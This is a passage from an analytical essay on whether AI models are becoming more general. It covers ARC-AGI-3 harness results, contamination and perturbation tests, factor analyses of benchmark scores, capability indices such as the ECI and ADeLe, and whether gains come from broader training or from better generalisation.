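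But Constantin's headline goes too far in attributing Astra's result to the harness and not the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and still scored only 38.3%, on games that the foundation had deliberately made easier than the Semi-Private ones. Astra needed both better memory and a better model to reach 99.9%.

Other groups got high scores by adding more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, in which a model writes a program that simulates the game. The model compares the program's predictions with what happens in the game, corrects the program, and then uses it to plan. In July, Schema reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

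Those scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. But the second attempts probably explain little of the difference between 95% and the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the same games with the official harness.

In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games. AVO has a persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA had first used it to write faster code for graphics chips, and changed only the tools and scoring to suit the games.

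NVIDIA's comparison probably uses scores from two different sets of games. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches the foundation's official score for Opus 5, which is presumably for the harder Semi-Private games. Some of the 70-point gain may therefore come from easier games. For example, another model scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the Semi-Private set in the foundation's tests.

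### Whether memory and tools count

Whether to count a harness as part of a model's generality depends partly on what the harness does. It seems reasonable to count a memory that works the same way for every task. A person who forgot their plan after each move would do badly at an unfamiliar game too. The developers also trained the model to work with this memory, so testing without it puts the model in an unusual situation.

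Counting advice about how to solve a particular kind of task is less reasonable. People came up with Schema's method of writing and testing a simulation, which is very good advice for a game with fixed rules. If a harness contains enough such advice, a high score is stronger evidence of the engineers' generality than of the model's.

High scores on familiar games may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The clearest example is a harness built at Duke University, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Anyone can play the 25 public games as often as they like, so a developer can keep adjusting a harness until it works on all of them.

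The best protection is to freeze the harness before the test and use games its developer has never seen. The competition does this, and its results are good evidence that a harness can help on new games. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card.

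Frieder's agents play a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which they can consult after the conversation has become too long to keep. The system doesn't update the network's parameters on the test games, so it learns each game entirely through its notes and the current conversation. By contrast, the breakthrough in the 2024 competition was test-time training, which fine-tunes the network during the test.

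This is in-context learning over many hours, and it is close to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill. But the network had to learn to use notes well, and Frieder's best results came from a combination of design, inference and training choices. One selected entry for each test used parameters trained further by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents at work.

The scoring also gives AI systems an advantage over people. Only moves in the game count, so a system can write a simulation and try a thousand plans in it without losing a point, while a person can rehearse perhaps a few moves mentally. An action count is still a fair measure of how much experience a system needs to understand a game, but it leaves out how much computation the system used.

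### Practice on similar puzzles

Memory and tools explain why the same model gets different scores, but not why models improved so quickly. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar things, or developers may have trained them on so many similar puzzles that the tests are no longer unfamiliar.

The foundation believes that practice has affected scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar ones. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, little in the test may be new to the model. Its skill would then come from extensive practice, the problem Chollet described, even though it had never seen a test question.

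*ARC-AGI-3* reports one piece of direct evidence that a model had learned from ARC data. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. Google may not have trained on the public puzzles deliberately, since many websites discuss them. The test also doesn't show how much this exposure raised the model's score.

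According to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The network is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model and presumably learned little besides grid puzzles. If so, a good part of ARC-AGI-2 requires practice with grid puzzles more than broad ability.

ARC Prize's results page also shows that success on the puzzles often doesn't carry over to the games:

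| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are almost equal on puzzles but far apart on games. Different harnesses could explain some of the gap, but no harness in the earlier table changes the same model's score by 70 points. A more likely explanation is that training on puzzles can raise a model's puzzle scores without teaching it to explore, remember and plan, as the games require.

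Practice explains less of the performance on ARC-AGI-3. The designers tried to make every game different, and the test games are not public. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of the game. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which a model couldn't do by remembering the public games.

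But it could have learned how to approach games of this kind. OpenAI had 25 public games to learn from, and could have made thousands more with the same controls and type of grid. Training on these games would make models better at quickly working out small, turn-based worlds with fixed rules. This would be a fairly broad skill, and much more than memorisation, but it might be less useful in a new job or a laboratory, where the rules are messier and actions can't be undone.

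Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this training happened. A good check would be to test the same models on new games with very different visuals and controls, written by people who have never seen ARC. If the scores fell sharply, practice would be the better explanation.

### How ARC Prize interprets the results

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation agreed that the model had surpassed the human standard for efficiency but, Constantin reports, did not claim that this was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Even a perfect score on 135 games would demonstrate only a small part of that ability.

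In the April version of its technical report, the foundation argued that AI reasoning works only where a model already has good knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback on its answers, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject. That contrast seems overstated. A contract lawyer reasons much better about contracts than a chemist does, mostly because the lawyer knows more about them.

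The report also said that innovations that change a whole field were still well beyond AI. By December, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team connected this proof with progress on ARC-AGI-3, since both involve setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The team saw 2026 as the year frontier AI showed it could exhaustively work through open problems once someone had stated them formally.

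The foundation now thinks the remaining weakness is in tasks that require a new idea, not just the use of known ones. It calls this the "invention gap" and plans to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

The foundation openly calls the gap a moving target, and sceptics may object that it finds a new gap each time a model closes the old one. Passing one of its tests therefore could not settle whether a system is AGI. But each test was also based on a more specific prediction about what models would find hard, and those predictions have held for shorter and shorter periods. AI systems took about five years to exceed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

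This is evidence that models are getting better at novel tasks, or at least that developers are getting faster at preparing them for a new kind of task. Faster preparation would also be useful, but it is closer to gaining skill through task-specific preparation than to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

### Familiar tests with small changes

Researchers can change an old test in a way that shouldn't matter, instead of inventing a new kind of task. A model that understands the problem should score about the same, while one that partly remembers the original or relies on superficial patterns should score lower.

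In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. This suggests that the older problems were in its training data, although the evidence would be stronger if people had found the older and newer problems equally hard.

Her main example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. A model that has learned to subtract whenever a problem includes "but 5 of them" will answer 185. Every model they tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

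The same 2024 project, GSM-Symbolic, also replaced the names and numbers in GSM8K, the set of math word problems mentioned earlier. Scores tended to fall even when only the numbers changed. Contamination can explain that drop, since a model may have memorized the original answer. It explains the kiwi problem less well, because a model that had memorized the original answer would get the altered version right. Models seem to fail on that problem because extra numbers in a word problem almost always matter.

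Mitchell calls this uneven pattern of ability "jagged intelligence". She argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but much less so in AI. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The kiwi results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. More recent tests have mixed results. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities are common online, so memory could account for much of the 61-point drop, though the new version may also be harder.

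Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both versions to human experts, or to a model whose training ended before the original test came out. If the experts or that model scored about the same on both versions while Astra's score fell, contamination would be the likely cause. If all the scores fell, the new version would just be harder.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment on visual change, described in the previous section, rearranging the objects in a scene didn't make the questions harder for people and hardly affected GPT-5.4, but the small model trained on similar questions did far worse. On that test at least, the large general-purpose model was much less brittle than the small specialised one.

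Open problems in mathematics avoid contamination almost completely, because no one has written down the answer for a model to learn. The 2026 proofs therefore show that models can go well beyond their training data in mathematics. They don't show that models are equally reliable on easy problems, since a researcher can have a model try an open problem many times and check each attempt.

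## Whether one general ability lies behind benchmark scores

Researchers can also look for generality in models' existing benchmark scores. If the models that do best at law also do best at medicine and coding, one general ability might be behind all three. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the same inference is valid for people, and AI researchers now use many of the same methods and have many of the same disagreements.

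### From correlations to a common factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Suppose a few hundred models take three benchmarks, and every pair has a correlation of 0.8:

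| | Law | Medicine | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Medicine | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Statisticians first rescale each benchmark to have a variance of 1, so three benchmarks have a total variance of 3. The amount of this total that the component captures is its eigenvalue. With k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with each other, the component's share is

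(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If three benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%, of the variance in their standardized scores. A single number for each model therefore captures most of the differences in all three scores. But the share would be 33% even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, because each one makes up a third of the total variance.

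Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. Each score is partly due to a common factor and partly due to something specific to that benchmark, including random error:

score = loading × factor + specific part

If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.89 reproduce the table above, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. The factor then accounts for 80% of the variance in each benchmark. This is less than the component's 87% because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark.

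Real data never fit one factor perfectly, so researchers need a rule for when to add another. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those usually found in random data of the same size. Some other rules keep more. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that one earlier study found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, while another found eight in the scores of 60 models.

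The psychologist Charles Spearman started the debate in 1904, when he noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain this pattern. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component of people's test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. The first component accounts for a larger share of the variance in AI models' scores.

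### One dominant factor in most studies

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so larger models tended to do better across the tests.

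In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found much the same thing in newer models. Parallel analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

The pattern also appears in creative tasks, which don't have right answers. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) scored 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, from jokes and metaphors to scientific ideas, and grouped the results into six areas. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people also did, creativity was significantly more general in models than in people.

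The 81.5% figure is probably a little too high. Beaty and colleagues averaged many datasets within each area before doing the factor analysis. Averaging cancels some of the random error in the separate scores, which raises the correlations between areas. Language models also judged the answers in 24 of the datasets, so a model whose style the judges favored could have scored higher in several areas at once. The researchers corrected for how severe each judge was, but that wouldn't remove a bias that all the judges shared.

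### Allowing for size and release date

Scores on different benchmarks may correlate because AI models were released at different times. A sample that includes models from several years will contain some that are bad at everything and some that are good at everything, and this alone produces high correlations. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

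Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation remains once they allow for date. Suppose each of the three benchmarks above has a correlation of 0.71 with release date. The correlation between two of them, with the effect of date removed, is

(0.8 − 0.71 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²) = 0.296 / 0.496 ≈ 0.60

and the first component's share falls from 87% to (1 + 2 × 0.60) / 3, or about 73%. So a benchmark can follow release date quite closely and still leave a large common factor behind.

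Krakauer made this adjustment for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size instead, using data from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Kearns fitted a curve to predict each task's score from the number of parameters, then correlated the unexplained parts of the scores between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

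Kearns concluded that the dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the common variance, is best explained as a proxy for size. That conclusion is too strong, because size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor, and an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial.

When Kearns also included size in the factor model, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. A version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions transformed the scores to correct for guessing and stretch out differences near the top of the scale, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

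Zhu adjusted for release date rather than model size, which leading companies rarely publish. The sample came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in July 2026 and contained 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%.

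Zhu had decided in advance that only a drop of at least 15 points would support the hypothesis. The drop was a tenth of a point too small, so Zhu reported a failure. The uncertainty matters much more than this shortfall. The 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, and counting each base model only once gave a drop of 24.1.

The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first component or factor | After adjustment |
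| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 areas | 81.5% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% (date) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance | Average correlation 0.64 → 0.48 (size) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% (date) |

Percentages of total variance and of common variance aren't comparable. Zhu's 74.5% is the first factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, its share would have been 100% whatever the data. The first principal component of the same scores explains 79.4% of the total variance, which is the better figure to compare with Krakauer's 90%.

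The adjusted figures aren't obviously the right ones. Newer models are better, so removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, including most of any general ability that models had steadily gained. The unadjusted share measures whether models have improved at everything together, while the adjusted share measures whether, among models released around the same time, those better at law also tend to be better at coding.

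### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer also argued that the common factor rose and then fell. The analysis divided 22 models into four periods and calculated the first component's share in each, using scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (maths), and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | First component's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
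| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 companies were all making bigger versions of the same kind of model, so models differed mainly in scale. Later, some developers concentrated on long chains of reasoning, tools or code, and their models' strengths diverged.

This is plausible, but the last row provides almost no evidence. Krakauer acknowledges that four models and four benchmarks are too few to test whether the pattern is real. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that high more often.

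The drop from 92% to 80% is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. Each period has a clear common factor, but Krakauer doesn't test whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

The share can also fall because models have outgrown the benchmarks. Suppose one ability really does determine every score, apart from random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability differs between models by a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between benchmarks is

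20² / (20² + 3²) = 400 / 409 ≈ 0.98

and with four benchmarks the first component has 98% of the variance. Now suppose better models bunch together near the top of the scale, so that ability differs by only 3 points. The correlation is 9 / 18, or 0.5, and the share drops to 63%. The models still have one general ability, but errors now make up half the variation in the scores. By late 2024, leading models were close to the maximum on several of Krakauer's benchmarks.

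Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as further evidence of specialisation, with models trading one ability off against another.

However, the subtraction itself makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks count about equally in the component, so removing it leaves roughly the difference between each score and that model's average. These differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average in maths must be below it on at least one other benchmark, even if maths training doesn't harm other skills. With five benchmarks, this alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25.

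The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Scores on the harder maths and science tests had a correlation of 0.59, and scores on grade-school maths and short programs had a correlation of 0.53. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, but 19 models are too few to describe those differences reliably.

The fall Krakauer found is compatible with Zhu's dominant factor because the two analyses address different questions with different samples. The fall appears only within short periods, when models are closer in ability, whereas Zhu pooled models with different release dates. When Krakauer also pooled models, adding them one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Zhu's benchmarks are also newer and harder, which leaves more room for models to differ.

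Parallel analysis of Zhu's data kept only one factor, even after adjusting for date. If the common factor had been breaking up since 2024, this sample from mid-2026 should have shown clearer signs of it. The factor may still have weakened somewhat, but there is little evidence that it did.

### Whether one number is enough

A second factor can help predict scores even if it is too small for parallel analysis to keep. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. The main targets were four benchmarks that imitate paid or practical work, such as serving a bank's customers or completing tasks on a command line.

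The simplest prediction used a model's average score on the remaining benchmarks, and it explained 77% of the variation in scores on the hidden one. Describing each model with three factors instead raised this to 81%. Three factors can distinguish two models that have the same average when one is stronger on academic questions and the other is stronger at using tools.

The improvement is small. It appeared with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but decision-tree methods gave the opposite result. Using three factors also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, not just those of practical work. One number therefore captures most of the differences between the models in the sample, and a few more capture a little of the rest.

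Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *AI Cartography*, using individual answers instead of total scores. They analysed more than 4,000 open models on questions from six benchmarks and compared six possible structures. They preferred the structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted answers kept out of the analysis at least as well as any alternative.

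They then estimated how each factor changes with model size, allowing for how developers had fine-tuned the models and who had submitted them. The general factor rose steeply and consistently with size. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, rose about half as steeply, and the other five specific factors hardly changed. Larger models were therefore better mainly at whatever the six benchmarks have in common. This is some of the best evidence here that scale brings broad improvement. However, the analysis compares existing models, so it can't show what would happen if a developer changed only the size.

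Other choices had narrower effects. Models with a chat template, a format for following users' instructions, scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair this kind of reasoning. Confirming this would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had been trained to follow instructions.

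Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent observations, though Hardy and colleagues try to allow for this. The more flexible structures still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that "reasoning" or "knowledge" in a benchmark's name corresponds to a distinct ability in the models.

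### Other explanations for a common factor

Even a strong common factor doesn't show that models have one general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. Suppose there are a hundred unrelated skills, and each test draws on 80 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 64 skills on average, so their scores will have a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8. Three such tests give the table at the start of this section, with a first component of 87%, even though nobody in the example has a general ability.

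For language models, the shared skills might include reading the question carefully, writing a clear answer and keeping track of what has already been established. Nearly every benchmark requires these skills. The features and procedures that networks reuse between tasks, described in the third section, could produce correlations between benchmark scores in the same way.

Shared training data could also explain why scores rise together. If a company adds data for every subject at once, scores can rise without any transfer, as in the first section's example of the forty professions. Contamination can also raise several scores together.

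Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, writes that psychologists who build tests usually try to show that a particular ability causes the answers, while benchmark developers tend to collect as many questions as they can and treat them as a representative sample of the skill. Factor analysis only describes how scores vary together, so applying it to a large collection of questions doesn't show that an ability causes the answers.

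Ilić and Gignac argued that their general factor was closer to achievement, meaning accumulated knowledge and practised skill, than to intelligence. They found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

Experiments can distinguish between some of these explanations. If one ability is responsible, training that improves it in one subject should improve scores in the others. In the reinforcement learning experiments described in the fourth section, training on maths raised scores in some subjects, barely changed them in others and sometimes lowered them. These results fit better with many partly overlapping skills than with a single ability that any subject can train, though the experiments used small models and narrow training.

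### Why a larger share is not greater generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues pointed out that a common factor describes a sample of test-takers and doesn't measure how general any one of them is. So a rise in the first component's share of the variance from 70% to 80% wouldn't mean that models had become more general.

Suppose four old models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a law test, and each gets the same score on a coding test. The correlation between the tests is 1, and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance. Four new models score 90 and 90, 90 and 95, 95 and 90, and 95 and 95 on the two tests. Among these four, the correlation is 0 and the first component accounts for only 50% of the variance, even though every new model is far better than every old one at both subjects.

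The share can even fall when a model gains a new ability. If only one developer teaches its model to play unfamiliar games, that model can do more than before, but its game score no longer matches its rank on other tests. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far ahead of Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-3's games but not on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles. This weakens the correlation between the two tests, but only because one model has an ability the other lacks. The share may rise again when competitors catch up.

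Correlations also don't show weaknesses that all models share. If every model lost 30 points when a question was shown as a picture instead of text, the correlations would be the same. Haznitrama and colleagues found a weakness of this kind with a visual search test, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without wasting moves. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, although the text contained no new information. People did about equally well with either format.

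The choice of tests matters too. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. At most ten models took it, so the figure is rough, but it shows how choosing similar benchmarks and leaving out tests that correlate weakly with them could produce a strong common factor.

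### Putting every model on one scale

A common factor is still useful for comparing models over time. Leading models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within one to three years, and few people test old models on new benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

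score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old model scores 20% on a medium benchmark and a new one scores 80%. The old model's odds of a right answer are 1 to 4 and the new model's are 4 to 1, which is 16 times as high. The new model then scores 30% on a hard benchmark that the old one was never tested on. If the two benchmarks' curves are equally steep, the old model's odds on the hard benchmark should be a sixteenth of the new model's, which means a score of about 3%.

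A value on the index means little by itself, but Epoch AI converts it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 nano had a value of about 139 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, had a value of about 142 and scored 19%.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including the ECI, and attributes it to reasoning models.

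This is good evidence that models are becoming more capable across a broad set of tests, but weaker evidence that they are becoming more general, because the index is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. If training greatly improved maths and coding but did nothing for other subjects, the index would still rise, by an amount that depended on how many of its benchmarks tested maths and coding. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model (*Our latest work*, 2026). This improves the estimates of uncertainty but doesn't test whether capability has more than one dimension.

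### Profiles of abilities

The alternative is to give each model several scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2025) developed a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. It has 18 scales for what a question demands, such as particular kinds of knowledge, logical reasoning or attention. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on every scale, starting from 0 for no demand.

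A question about a rare tax exemption might be at level 4 for specialist knowledge but level 1 for calculation. A long chain of simple sums might be the reverse. The researchers compare a model's successes and failures at each level to estimate its ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds about half the time. The 18 estimates form the model's profile.

ADeLe's main advantage over the ECI is that it bases difficulty on the content of the questions. The ECI treats a benchmark as hard if models do badly on it, whatever the reason. With ADeLe, a researcher can see that a model with level 4 knowledge and level 2 calculation will probably fail a tax question that needs both, and why. The researchers could use the profiles to predict success on individual questions, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks. The disadvantages are that people had to choose the 18 scales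 and write the guidelines, and that a language model's ratings may not match what makes a question hard for another model.

Profiles also measure trends in generality better. Models are becoming broader if their weakest abilities improve from one generation to the next, and more specialised if only their strongest ones do. Zhou and colleagues compared 15 language models and found that newer ones were generally stronger, but had improved unevenly. Models trained to reason improved most on scales such as logical reasoning, while knowledge depended more on model size.

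Rankings by area suggest that newer models are uneven too. On Beaty and colleagues' creative tasks, the best models overall were usually near the top in every area, but their order varied, with some better at stories and others at scientific ideas.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the ECI's single scale into four and adds human scores for comparison. On the scale for agentic work, which means carrying out tasks over many steps, the best models had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist by summer 2026. On the scale for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. If the trend stays linear, they will pass the top human groups in 2027 and 2028.

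Those dates are uncertain because four of the ten estimation runs reached a different solution, which places the human groups slightly differently and shifts the dates by a few months to several years.

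## Whether training has become broader or generalisation has

Newer models do better on almost every kind of test. This may be because developers train them on more kinds of task, or because the models have become better at tasks outside their training. As the first section explained, scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The case that only the training has become broader

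Leech (2025), in *AI in 2025*, the editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, argued that broader training was still enough of an explanation, because the year's progress fitted training that brings "more things in-distribution rather than generalising very far". In Leech's view, models had improved at what developers optimised them for, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but not hugely at everything else. In the first section's example, the network would practise the exams of more professions each year but still fail any exam it hadn't practised.

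Leech divided apparent progress into four parts:

- real growth in general ability
- growth in hidden contamination
- training aimed at a small, fixed set of benchmark questions
- reinforcement learning aimed at a small set of narrow but useful tasks

Leech guessed, with low confidence, that 25% of the gain in models' scores reflects broader ability and another 25% reflects improvement on narrow tasks. If a model's average score rose by 20 points, about five points would then come from broader ability. Another five would come from narrow improvements, which would still be useful to people who do those tasks. People outside the companies have no good way to check these estimates.

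The measures of progress that Leech distrusted least, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and the ADeLe profiles described in the previous section, showed that models improved at least as fast in 2025 as before. Leech wasn't convinced, because developers are under heavy pressure to raise any score that people watch.

The ADeLe profiles also somewhat support the sceptical view. The standard deviation of a model's abilities across the scales was 0.50 for GPT-3, 0.83 for GPT-4 and o1, and 0.89 for o3. Of the four, only o3 scored below its predecessor on some abilities (11% of them, or two if the analysis used all 18 scales). But GPT-3 was weak at nearly everything, so its abilities could not vary much, and the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is small.

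A more recent sign comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Its Kimi blog describes training Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning on "hundreds of downstream domains" at once, and reports consistent gains in every one. The controlled experiments in the fourth section used at most six subjects. If a company can train on hundreds, a model can become much more useful without getting any better at generalising to subjects it wasn't trained on.

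### The case that AI is already general

Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote shortly before 2025 that "our AI is now general". In *General intelligence*, he contrasts today's models with the specialised systems of earlier decades, which could beat people at recognising images or recommending films but did nothing else. Current models and the software around them can do a very wide range of tasks, often as well as people can.

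Gonzalez uses "general" to mean breadth, the first of the four meanings in the first section. Leech asks about novelty (whether models can handle tasks unlike those they were trained on) and about the transfer that would make this possible. A model trained separately on a thousand tasks would be general in Gonzalez's sense and would also confirm Leech's suspicion, so both could be right.

One possible disagreement is that Gonzalez expects people to use these models in ways their developers never imagined. A developer can't deliberately train a model for a use nobody has thought of, so this is partly a claim about novelty, though a fairly weak one. Perhaps nobody at an AI company has imagined a beekeeper asking for a hive inspection schedule in the form of a sea shanty, but the pretraining data contains plenty about both bees and shanties.

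### Taking a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to remove a subject from training and see how much of the ability remains. A developer trains two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy never sees the subject. If S is the score before this training, F is the score after full training and R is the score after training without the subject, then the share of the gain that survives is

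(R − S) / (F − S)

A share near 0 means the model needed data on that subject, while a share near 1 means it could get the ability from everything else it learned.

Moonshot came close to running this experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and their predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The share that survived is therefore

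(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 0.83

This probably understates the loss a little, because the full version was already close to the top of the scale. Each model also had three attempts at every task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which hides some failures. The share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the cuts look more serious.

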